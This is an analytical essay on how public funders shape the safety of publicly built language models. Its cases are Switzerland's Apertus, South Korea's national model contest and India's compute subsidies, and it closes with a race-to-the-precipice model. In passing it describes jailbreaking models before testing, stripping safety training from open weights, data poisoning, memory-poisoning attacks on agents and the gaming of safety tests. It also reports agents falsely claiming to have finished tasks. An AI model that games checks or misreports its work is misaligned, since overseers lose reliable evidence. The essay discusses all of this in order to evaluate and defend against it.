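Switzerland's Apertus is a useful example of the safety practices a public project adopts, because its developers published almost everything about how they built it. Apertus is a language model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), released it in September 2025 and updated it to version 1.5 in July 2026. Anyone can download the weights, so a compute program cannot apply most of its sanctions to the model.

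### A grant of six million GPU hours

CSCS granted the project time on Alps, its supercomputer in Lugano, which uses the same type of chip as Isambard-AI and has about twice as many. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) puts the 70B model's main training run at about 6 million GPU hours. That is more than four times the largest award in the UK research call and would cost about $16 million at $2.74 per GPU hour.

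The run took an estimated 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For version 1.5, the team trained the 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens, bringing the total to roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 5 trillion more tokens would take it over the threshold. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, promises Apertus 2 in "months, not years" in its notice *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). If the team builds that model by training the current one further, it could face the heavier EU duties that public models have so far avoided.

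CSCS both paid for the computing and helped to develop Apertus, so the organisation that could have withheld GPU hours was also part of the team. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute their safety choices to the law, the openness of the weights and their own values, not to a term of the grant. Apertus is therefore better evidence of its developers' intentions than of a funder's power over developers.

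### Opt-outs applied to old data

The training data came mostly from copies of the web made between 2013 and 2024. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask AI companies not to copy their sites, but many added that request only recently. Dataset builders who honor these requests at all usually check the file as it was when the site was copied, so copies made before the request was added stay in use.

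The Apertus team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest English and non-English sites, up to a million of each. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from every earlier year too. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team kept sites without a readable file.

The team also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and removed the 5% of documents in each of nine languages that a classifier scored as most toxic.

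Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept that anyone can undo the safety training of a downloaded model, so they want these filters to deal with harmful material before the model learns it. But the filters are poorly suited to the most dangerous material. The toxicity classifier screens for violence, abuse, and bias about race, gender, religion or disability. A scientific paper on making a virus spread more easily would pass it and stay in the data unless its publisher had opted out.

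### Training that leaves gaps

A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text from the tokens before it. If it sees a passage often enough, it may learn to recite it. The Apertus team used a method called Goldfish loss to prevent this. The model still reads the whole text, but training ignores its prediction for about one token in 50:

Loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

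P is the probability the model gives to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for all others, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. A calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines whether a token is skipped, so a repeated passage has the same gaps each time. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten gaps. To recite the passage, the model must guess the token at each gap, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest of its output diverge from the passage.

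To test the method, the team inserted passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They gave the model the start of each passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.18 even for passages that appeared 128 times, much the same as for passages that were not in the training data.

The method fails when a text exists in many slightly different versions. An extra line break changes the calculation and moves the gaps, so tokens hidden in one version are visible in another. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible.

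This does a lot for copyright and privacy but much less for model safety, because a model that can't recite a chemistry textbook may still answer questions about its contents.

### The charter

The project wrote its values down in the Swiss AI Charter, since renamed the Apertus Charter. One of its 11 articles requires the AI to refuse requests involving violence or illegal activity, and another bars it from seeking power or trying to preserve itself. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and among those with an opinion, agreement averaged 97% across the articles. Few people were likely to object to principles such as preventing harm, so the survey shows that the charter isn't controversial but is little evidence that its details are right.

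The charter then influenced training, but on a narrower range of topics than its articles cover. The team used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort about 450,000 prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones. For the 16% classed as controversial, the team also had Qwen score possible answers from 1 to 9 using the charter. Training made Apertus more likely to give answers that ranked high against ten of its own earlier attempts. For the remaining prompts, an existing scoring model rated answers on general qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, without using the charter.

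Questions counted as "controversial" if the answer depends on a person's ideology. Technical questions with one correct answer went into the other group. A request for the steps to make a toxin could easily fall into that second group, where the charter's article on preventing harm was not used directly in scoring.

Version 1.5 added a separate training stage for following the charter. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) shows that the released 8B model went through this stage but the more capable 70B model did not. The 70B model did receive other training on preferred answers, so its training didn't simply ignore the charter. Still, a funder that required only that the project publish its values would have had no grounds to object to the missing stage.

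### Safety scores for five European projects

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus and many other models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on subjects including biological weapons, cybercrime and harassment. Some requests are direct, while others use jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

Their results allow a comparison with four other European projects that trained models on public supercomputers. EuroLLM comes from a European consortium, Salamandra from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Minerva from Sapienza University in Rome, and Teuken from a German project. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with. The last column gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns about 25%.

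| Model | All harmful requests | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroLLM 9B | 6.0% | 3.4% | 6.6% | 58.4% |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | 8.0% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 65.3% |
| Salamandra 7B | 14.5% | 10.3% | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 31.9% | 10.3% | 36.2% | 69.6% |
| Minerva 7B | 33.9% | 23.8% | 35.9% | 30.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2% | 16.2% | 39.0% | 60.9% |
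| Teuken 7B | 45.3% | 53.3% | 43.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 10.6% | 13.1% | 10.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 38.8% | 24.7% | 41.6% | 87.5% |

Public money and European law did not produce a single standard of safety. EuroLLM 9B complied with 6% of the harmful test requests and Teuken with 45%, though both are small models built by European teams on public computers. Their developers' training choices probably explain most of the difference.

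For Apertus, part of the gap was deliberate. The team didn't try to make the model resist jailbreaks, since it expected that attackers could remove the safeguards anyway. It left protection against jailbreaks to the companies and institutions that run the model for users. It also worried that a model trained to refuse too much would be less useful. EuroLLM's scores weaken that reasoning a little, because the 22B version resisted jailbreaks far better than Apertus 70B and scored only about four points lower on general knowledge.

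HarmBench measures whether a model complies with a request, not whether the instructions it gives would work. Minerva scores barely better than guessing on general knowledge, so it is less worrying when Minerva explains how to build a weapon than when Llama does.

The Apertus team also used a benchmark that covers 12 languages. On requests about crime, the 70B model's harm scores ranged from 38% to 44% across languages, so its safeguards don't appear to work only in English. But its harm scores were high, ranging from 38% to 58% depending on the category and language, while the benchmark's creators had reported averages of 21% to 45% for other open-weight models.

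### Tests by hand before release

Before the first release, the team also tested the model by hand for five risks: disinformation in less common languages, weapons of mass harm, military tactics, false medical claims and claims about private people. For the weapons tests, they jailbroke the model first, assuming a malicious user would do the same.

The team asked the jailbroken model for instructions for weapons that someone could make at home. The model named worrying ingredients and gave fragments of instructions, but nothing more useful than what a person could quickly find elsewhere. The team then described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked what would happen. The model gave general safety warnings but never identified that the procedures could produce a weapon. The team concluded that the risk was low enough and that nothing it had found justified a delay.

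This was more than the law required of a model of this size, and testing the model without its safeguards was the right approach. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't say what result would have stopped the release. The tests also focused on household weapons, which leaves out the case of a trained biologist who wants help with one difficult step.

The manual tests expanded to cover nine risks for version 1.5. The additions include offensive hacking and attacks hidden in images, which became possible once the model could process images.

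### Who required what

The Apertus project did most on transparency, publishing its data sources, code, training recipes and intermediate versions. It also accepted a worse model for the sake of legal compliance. When the team removed training examples with restrictive licences from one test mixture, the average score across 13 tests fell from 0.47 to 0.44. The project did much less on severe misuse, running only standard benchmarks and a round of manual testing.

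| Practice | Main purpose | Who required it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Legal compliance | EU AI Act, for models offered in the EU |
| Applying 2025 opt-outs to older data | Legal compliance | Developers, apparently going beyond the Act |
| Limiting memorisation | Copyright and privacy | Developers |
| Publishing data, code and intermediate versions | Transparency | Developers |
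| Charter | Everyday behaviour, including refusals | Developers |
| Weapons tests before release | Protection against severe misuse | Developers |
| Acceptable-use policy | Limits on misuse | Developers |

The funder doesn't appear in the last column. The AI Act appears only once because of its open-source exemption and its compute threshold. Every measure against severe misuse was voluntary, so a less careful team could have received the same 6 million GPU hours and skipped those measures.

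In June 2026 the home page of the Swiss AI Initiative, the program behind Apertus, described the model as "Compliant at Scale". By the autumn the initiative had changed this to "Responsible at Scale", but the features listed under the heading were the same: respecting opt-outs, removing personal information and preventing memorisation. These are all worth having, but they don't include testing for dangerous abilities, and a government official could easily take "responsible" to mean that they do.

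### What a funder can't do after release

A funder can require almost any test before the weights go online. Afterwards it can't control what people do with them.

Version 1.5 of Apertus has an acceptable-use policy, and the download page records that each user accepts it. This gives the team a way to contact users about updates. But the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone pass on copies, and someone who gets the model from a friend or another website may never see the policy. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads. Many will be repeat downloads by the same users, but no funder could find all the copies, let alone recall them.

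Safety training can also be undone, as the cheap retraining of Llama 2 showed. With Apertus, an attacker may not need to retrain anything. Xu and colleagues list separate downloads for each stage of training, including the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. These versions help researchers see what each stage changes, but they also let a user pick a version from before the final safety training.

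Organisations that run the model for other people have more control. CSCS offers Apertus 1.5 to Swiss academics through its own service, and Public AI offers it to the public. Both can filter requests and block users. That protects people from harmful answers and stops casual misuse, but someone planning an attack can run a private copy.

A power of recall would also remove much of the model's appeal, because users such as the canton of Ticino and Bajour, a news site in Basel, would not want a model that someone else could switch off. Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without depending on a commercial provider, and Bajour runs it on local machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts (CSCS, 2026).

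Funders therefore have to enforce a safety condition before release, and they should apply it to the model as an attacker could modify it. For example, a funder could require that the model, with its safeguards removed, give a novice no more help in making a weapon than the best model already available to download. If the model failed this test, the team could keep the weights private and offer structured access, or release only a smaller model.

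The funder keeps some influence after release if the team wants to build another model. Apertus's developers plan regular updates, and each will need a lot of time on Alps. CSCS could make the next grant depend on how the team dealt with reports of harm from the last version. The project already has a public page where users can report bad outputs, so the evidence would be easy to collect.

### What outsiders can inspect

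Supporters of open models reply that openness is itself a safety measure. Researchers can search Apertus's training data for dangerous material, compare the model before and after each training stage, or rerun the safety tests, whereas the public has to trust a company's description of a closed model's data and tests.

The argument is strong for errors that someone can find by looking. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that licence filtering reduced the model's average score on their 13 tests from 0.443 to 0.417. Those figures match its scores on one of the tests, a measure of social bias. The averages in the published results are 0.466 and 0.435. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, but readers can catch it only because the team published every score. The team also disclosed that it had deliberately trained the model on a small amount of poisoned data to study data poisoning, and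 it released that data. A closed developer could train a model on poisoned data without its users knowing.

Inspection has limits, however. Nobody outside a large company or a national computing centre has 6 million GPU hours to repeat the training, and searching 15 trillion tokens for dangerous material takes expertise as well as computing. Even when people can inspect a model, they may not. Most importantly, outsiders can't begin until the developers publish, and if the weights come out on the same day, outsiders will find any serious problem too late to stop the release. A funder could fix this fairly cheaply by requiring the team to publish the data and methods, or give them to independent testers, a month or two before releasing the weights.

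### Does one more open model add risk?

The other reply is that a model like Apertus adds little danger because stronger open models already exist. On a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, where guessing scores 25%, Apertus 70B scored 31%. Qwen2.5 72B scored 47% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 60%, and both were free to download before Apertus came out. Someone who wanted help with chemistry or biology for a bad purpose would have no reason to choose Apertus. Version 1.5 is better than its predecessor, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail models for which only the weights are released.

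This argument is persuasive for most kinds of misuse, and it is a good reason not to burden today's public models with the tests that a frontier developer should run. It is less persuasive in areas where a public model is unusually good. Apertus trained on more than 1,800 languages and translates Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, better than Llama 3.3 70B. That helps Romansh speakers, but it also helps anyone who wants to write propaganda aimed at them. The developers tested for this risk and found that software for detecting AI text still caught the model's output. They also found that in the rarest languages, readers could spot it from its mistakes, though that protection will weaken as the model improves.

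The argument also relies on comparing each new model with whatever is already available, so it could justify a long series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last. A funder can avoid this by repeating the comparison for every version and for the specific things the model does well. A Swiss model that became the best open model for virology, even if it was worse than Llama at everything else, would need a much more careful review than one that was the best for Romansh.

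### Have other developers copied Apertus?

If public projects spread safety norms, we should see other developers adopting their practices. The Apertus team hoped for this. In *Apertus*, EPFL's announcement of the first release, project co-leader Martin Jaggi called the model a "blueprint" for trustworthy and sovereign AI.

Most of the available examples, including Ticino and Bajour, involve using Apertus rather than copying how its developers work. Researchers at EPFL came closer to copying when they made Apertus one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical language models. But EPFL helped build Apertus, so this is little evidence of what developers elsewhere will do.

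Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Apertus has partnered with Proton, the company behind the AI assistant Lumo. Proton's users can volunteer feedback that the Apertus researchers will use to improve their model. This gives a public project information from a company, but it isn't evidence that Proton has adopted the project's rules on data or testing. In September 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative held a summit for builders of open-source language models, subtitled "Blueprints for Global Collaboration". The summit may have spread good practice, but the fact that it took place doesn't show this.

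The evidence that Apertus copied others is better. It took goldfish loss from earlier academic research, and the idea of training a model against a written set of principles from Anthropic, a private company. Apertus was also trained on about 157,000 examples from EuroLLM's multilingual instruction data, so one European public project did build on another's work, though it took data rather than a safety practice. These cases show that developers adopt each other's methods when they are published in a usable form.

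Developers can also inherit some of Apertus's practices without deciding to adopt them. A hospital that fine-tunes Apertus gets a model that was not trained on the pages the Apertus team deleted and that rarely reproduces its training text verbatim. Fine-tuning is less likely to undo these properties than to undo refusals, although the hospital could still add problematic data. Developers who want a model they can defend to a data protection officer may choose Apertus for this reason.

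A more direct test would take little work. The team published the tools it used to apply opt-outs to old data, so a researcher could search other developers' code and technical reports for those tools and check whether the developers began deleting older pages only after September 2025. The researcher could also look for weapons tests on jailbroken models. If developers copied the opt-out tools but not the weapons tests, the project would have spread a norm about copyright without improving model safety.

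## What national model contests reward: South Korea and India

The Apertus team got its 6 million GPU hours from a partner, but South Korean teams have to compete for theirs. The country's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to build a national AI model. At each stage it scores the teams, gives the best ones more chips and drops the rest. A team that fears being dropped will put its staff and GPU hours into whatever earns points, so the scoring rule may affect safety work more than any statement of principles.

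### From five teams to two

South Korea's contest began in June 2025. Its goal was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry first chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, then changed its rules to add another team and selected the startup Motif Technologies. Motif was eliminated in August. The ministry expects to pick two finalists from the remaining three teams in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

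Surviving teams receive a lot of computing power. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, quotes an official who valued the support for the current stage at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, based on the cost of renting the chips for six months. The ministry promised around 1,000 chips, which must mean 1,000 per team, because if three teams shared them, the price would be an implausible $20 per GPU hour.

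A thousand chips supply about 4.4 million GPU hours in six months, three times the largest award in the UK research call. The safety work and delay in the earlier startup example cost $700,000, which is just over 2% of the value of this support. To stay in the contest, a team would almost certainly accept a safety condition that cost this much.

The chips are Nvidia B200s (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*), and each is more than twice as fast as those in Isambard-AI. If a team used its whole allocation for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only a seventh of South Korea's own threshold of 10²⁶. LG and SK Telecom can add their own chips, but they would need a great many before Korean law required the extra safety work. For now, the contest's rules are the more promising place for such a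 requirement.

### What counts as built from scratch

The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had trained from scratch, starting from random parameters instead of adapting an existing model. Naver Cloud's entry included an image-processing component that used parameters from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry ruled that the model was not independent enough. A critic also accused Upstage of adapting a Chinese model, and Upstage responded by showing its training records to outside experts.

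This rule also affects safety, because a team that adapts a foreign model can inherit some of that model's training to refuse harmful requests, while a team that starts from random parameters has to do all of that training itself. A contest that rewards independence therefore gives teams more safety work without necessarily giving them points for it.

Upstage's response is also a useful precedent. Developers often treat training records as trade secrets, but Upstage opened its records quickly when its place in the contest was in doubt, so a ministry that asked for safety test logs would probably get them.

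### Where the points went in the second round

The second round was scored out of 100. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests of a model's abilities, were worth 40 points. Of these, 25 came from an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body. Experts awarded up to 35 points and users up to 25, split between professional AI users (15) and members of the public (10).

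최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개*, give each team's results.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif came last despite having the best benchmark results. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) describes the objection it filed. Motif had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and LG 31, but the 16-point gap shrank to about four points in the contest. The published numbers fit a conversion of four index points to one contest point. Motif then lost 4.8 points to LG on user scores, more than its benchmark lead. It asked whether users had known whose model they were testing, since a famous brand might have swayed them.

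The ministry replied that the project was about practical use as well as performance. It had raised the weight of usability in the experts' marks from 10 points to 15, and it said the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand. It first announced only which teams had advanced, then published the full scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams consented.

The published scoring breakdown has no heading for safety. The NIA's tests or the experts' marks may have included some safety questions, but these aren't scored separately. A team deciding how to use its next 100,000 GPU hours could see that usability was worth 15 points, but not how many points, if any, safety was worth.

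### Tested by the safety institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute carried out a safety evaluation for the national model project, according to its head, Kim Myung-joo, who was interviewed in 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. The safety of these models was therefore not left entirely to general law. Kim stressed that the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. Kim gave no scores in the interview and didn't say whether the evaluation affected any team's ranking.

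The institute has been cautious about publishing results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이, 2026) reports that in May 2026 it listed 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested over 16 months and what the tests covered, but gave no scores. People in the industry suspected that the institute didn't want to expose a gap between the national project's models and those of the largest foreign companies. Kim has since promised to publish nearly everything unless the company concerned refuses, but a company whose model did badly has the strongest reason to refuse. The ministry could remove this veto by making publication a condition of entering the contest.

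Some of the institute's results are public but don't identify the models. The institute and its counterpart in Singapore tested AI agents and found that they sometimes looked up or disclosed sensitive information while carrying out ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks weren't reliably good at protecting data, and some claimed to have finished a task without using the tools it required. In October 2026 the institute reported that none of seven models fully resisted attacks on agents. When attackers planted false information in an agent's long-term memory, they succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, according to 이데일리's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다* (2026).

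The joint tests suggest that a contest can't rely on benchmark points to reward safety indirectly. This weakens one argument for leaving safety out of the scoring, which is that a more capable model understands instructions better and so makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The results can't be used to rank SK Telecom against Upstage.

Korean models also need tests in Korean. Kim pointed out that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a good score abroad may be a poor guide to how a model treats Korean users. *KT, 한국형 AI 안전성 평가 기준 공개* (서, 2026) describes a test covering both images and text that the telecoms company KT and Korea University released in June. Its subjects include the Dokdo islands, which Japan also claims, and rental deposit fraud. *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개* (서, 2026) reports that KT also helped produce XL-SafetyBench, a set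 of 5,500 test items based on the languages and cultures of ten countries.

A funder would have to choose carefully among such questions. A model causes serious harm if it helps a fraudster empty someone's savings. An unpopular answer about Dokdo may offend people, but fixing it does nothing to prevent a cyberattack. If a contest combined both kinds of question into one safety score, a team could offset poor results on dangerous requests with good results on politically sensitive topics.

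### What a point of safety would be worth

We can compare the two investments using the Korean weights. If the third round used the second round's rules and the three remaining teams repeated their scores, LG would finish 0.9 points behind Upstage and be eliminated.

Now suppose LG still has a tenth of its GPU hours left, about 440,000. Spending them on capability would raise its Artificial Analysis score by 4 points, while spending them on safety would raise its score on a 100-point safety test from 50 to 80. Both gains are invented for this example. The table shows what LG would earn from each choice if the ministry took the safety points from the experts' 35 points and left the other rules unchanged.

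| Points available for safety | Gain from spending on capability | Gain from spending on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 (invented) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 (invented) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

When safety earns no points, LG should spend everything on capability. It would then score 70.0 and pass Upstage by a tenth of a point. If it chose safety instead, its model would be much safer, but it would miss the final.

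If safety were worth 2 points in the contest, LG would still spend the GPU hours on capability. Safety becomes the better use of them once it is worth more than about 3.3 points. At 5 points, each point on the safety test would earn 0.05 contest points, a fifth of what a point on the capability index earns. LG would choose safety anyway, because in this example the same GPU hours would raise its safety score by 30 points or its capability score by 4.

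LG would soon go back to capability. If raising the safety test score from 80 to 90 took another 440,000 GPU hours, LG would earn only 0.5 points, less than it would earn by spending those hours on capability. LG could also ignore safety altogether, since it would lose only 5 points for a safety score of zero and could make them up by gaining 20 points on the capability index.

A minimum safety score rules out that approach. Suppose no team can advance with less than 70 on the safety test. LG would then have to gain 20 points, which would take about 290,000 GPU hours if progress is steady. The remaining 150,000 hours would earn it about 0.3 points for capability, not enough to catch Upstage. If Upstage had already scored 75 on the safety test, it could spend all its spare hours on capability. The minimum would therefore favour teams that had worked on safety early. A funder should want that,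 provided it announced the rule at the start.

Safety scores above 70 earn nothing extra, though, so the contest gives a team with 71 no reason to aim for 90, even if the improvement would take little work. The ministry could fix this by keeping the minimum and awarding a few points for scores above it.

Another option is to reduce the reward for capability. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* that Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, suggested using foreign indices such as Artificial Analysis' either as a pass mark or for only 20–30% of the score. Otherwise, he argued, the national budget gets optimised for a foreign leaderboard. Lee was not writing about safety, but a team that had reached the pass mark would gain nothing from another index point, so safety would need far fewer points to be worth the effort.

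### How teams could game a minimum

The contest has already led to a dispute about benchmark gaming. In July 2026 the American data company AfterQuery reportedly approached Korean teams with data and methods that could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no evidence that models had systematically memorised answers. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (서, 2026) reports that, according to people in the industry, testers see only a model's answers, which don't reveal how a team trained it.

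A safety test has the same weakness. If teams know the questions, they can train a model to refuse those questions and little else. The safety institute could keep its questions secret and change them every round. It could also compare the model's answer to a test question with its answers to the same request reworded. A large difference would suggest that the team had trained for the test.

A simpler way to score well on a safety test is to refuse every question on a sensitive subject. A model that declined all chemistry questions would do well on a test about chemical weapons but be useless to a chemistry student. It would lose some points under the Korean weights, because users and experts would notice the refusals. A better protection is to include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to store bleach safely, and deduct points for refusing them.

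Teams could also submit a safer system than the one they release, for example by putting a filter in front of the model for the test and then publishing the weights without it. The minimum should therefore apply to the exact version the team plans to release. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, suggested recording which model version and system each evaluation used so that others could repeat it. Park was thinking of usability, but this record is even more important for safety tests.

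Repeated attempts are a problem because every test involves some luck. Suppose the test has 400 questions and a model must answer 70% of them safely. A model whose true rate is 66% has about a 5% chance of passing. If its team can submit five versions, each facing fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%, even if none is safer than the first. The institute could limit the number of attempts or average their scores. A longer test would also help, but it would cost more. Kim noted that testing agents already takes more computing than testing answers, because each task is longer and testers have to run it many times.

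A team's easiest way to pass may be to negotiate a lower pass mark. The ministry agreed the second round's criteria with the teams and planned to consult the three remaining teams about the third round's. Consulting companies about usability makes sense because they know what their customers need, but it makes less sense to let them decide how safe their own models must be. The safety institute could set the minimum safety standard instead. Kim says the institute provides evidence and leaves decisions to others, so the ministry would have to give it that job.

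Finally, teams may doubt that the government would enforce the rule. If two of the three teams failed, the ministry would have to hold the final with one model or let an unsafe one through. *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* (유, 2026) describes repeated changes to the contest's format and criteria, and the extra place in January showed that an elimination can lead to a new rule, so a team might reasonably expect an exception. A smaller penalty would be more believable. For example, the ministry could withhold a failing team's chips until it passed a second test, and eliminate the team only if it failed again.

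The government could also attach conditions to a bigger prize. It plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), nearly 40 times the value of the chips in the contest's current stage, into a separate program for frontier AI starting in March 2027. It is considering incentives for the contest's finalists to join that program. A minimum safety score for entry would matter to every team that hoped to take part.

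### India chooses builders without elimination rounds

India selects its national model builders from proposals. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program that the cabinet approved in March 2024, the government subsidises time on private companies' chips. By late 2025 it was offering more than 38,000 chips at about ₹65 per GPU hour, then roughly 75 US cents. In April 2025 it chose its first builder, the startup Sarvam AI, which was to receive 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. By September it had chosen 12 builders, including BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen presented one with 17 billion.

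Davies and Vipra think that such subsidies suit a government that wants to support its AI industry, but that subsidies alone cannot make a country technologically independent, because private suppliers still provide the computing. The subsidies can give a government leverage over the companies that build models. At the H100 rental price of $2.74 per GPU hour, a developer paying 75 cents saves about $2. The startup with $700,000 of safety costs should therefore accept the condition for any allocation above about 350,000 GPU hours. Sarvam's 4,096 chips would supply nearly 18 million GPU hours in six months, about 50 times that threshold.

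A builder risks less by spending time on safety in India than in South Korea. Sarvam doesn't lose its chips if BharatGen does better on a benchmark, so it can release its model more slowly with less risk than LG can. But it also can't win BharatGen's chips by having the safer model. Without a ranking, the government has to write what it wants into each builder's agreement and release the computing in instalments as the builder delivers. The gates that Singh and Sengupta proposed for Indian grants would work this way.

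The mission also makes safety a priority area through a program called Safe and Trusted AI, which has funded research on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and making a trained model forget particular information. But if a university developed a good way to find bias in Hindi text, it would help Sarvam's model only if Sarvam chose to use it or its agreement required it to.

Language would be the hardest part of a minimum safety score in India. BharatGen aims to serve all 22 languages that the constitution lists. If a test had 400 questions in each, reviewers would have 8,800 answers to read, which would take about 290 hours at two minutes each. Paying them would be a small expense compared with millions of GPU hours, but finding people who know both the language and the dangerous subject matter could take much longer than the reading. The pass mark would have to apply to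 each language separately. Otherwise, a model that scored 90 in 21 languages and 30 in the last would average 87 and pass easily, even though it would answer most dangerous requests in the last language.

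## Whether public programs intensify competition between developers and countries

A Korean team that uses its last GPU hours for safety can lose its place to a rival that uses them for capability. Public funding could create the same pressure between countries, or push a frontier developer to release a model sooner than it wants to. How much pressure there is depends mostly on how close the publicly funded teams are to the frontier.

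### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitive pressure as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

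A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A large µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, the leader has 1.5, the runner-up has 1.2 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would do this, because a nearly 20% chance of success is better than letting the leader win, which it values at nothing. The leader can stop this only by lowering its safety to 0.3, at which point the runner-up would have to give up all precautions to catch it. In general:

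leader's safety = lead over the runner-up ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

In this case the lead is 0.3, so the chance of a disaster is 70%. If e were 0.5, the leader could adopt a safety level of 0.6 without falling behind, and the chance would fall to 40%.

Adding a publicly funded team with a capability of 0.4 changes nothing. If the team's capability is 1.4, it cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the chance of a disaster to 90%. So a newcomer behind the leader makes the leader less careful only if it is more capable than the existing runner-up.

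The next table averages over all possible draws of capability, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge about capabilities all raise the risk in this model. Knowledge raises it because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Extra teams don't always raise the risk, though. If µ is 4, enmity (e) is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team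 rarely beats four others.

### Which assumptions fit a public program

The assumption about knowledge fits well because companies and governments can look up rivals' scores on public leaderboards, and the Korean ministry published its contestants' results.

Some enmity is also plausible. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes growing worries, even among American allies, about a US law that can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. It also reports that South Korea's lead AI strategist called for freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China technology race. But disliking dependence on a foreign model is much milder than considering its success as bad as a disaster.

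The winner-takes-all assumption poorly describes public AI programs. A Swiss canton that wants to translate confidential documents loses nothing when an American company builds a better coding agent. Chatham House thinks only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while other countries mostly pursue readiness, public services or a few specialised fields.

The assumption that all teams draw their capability from the same range fits worst, because a university group with a public grant has a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's chips.

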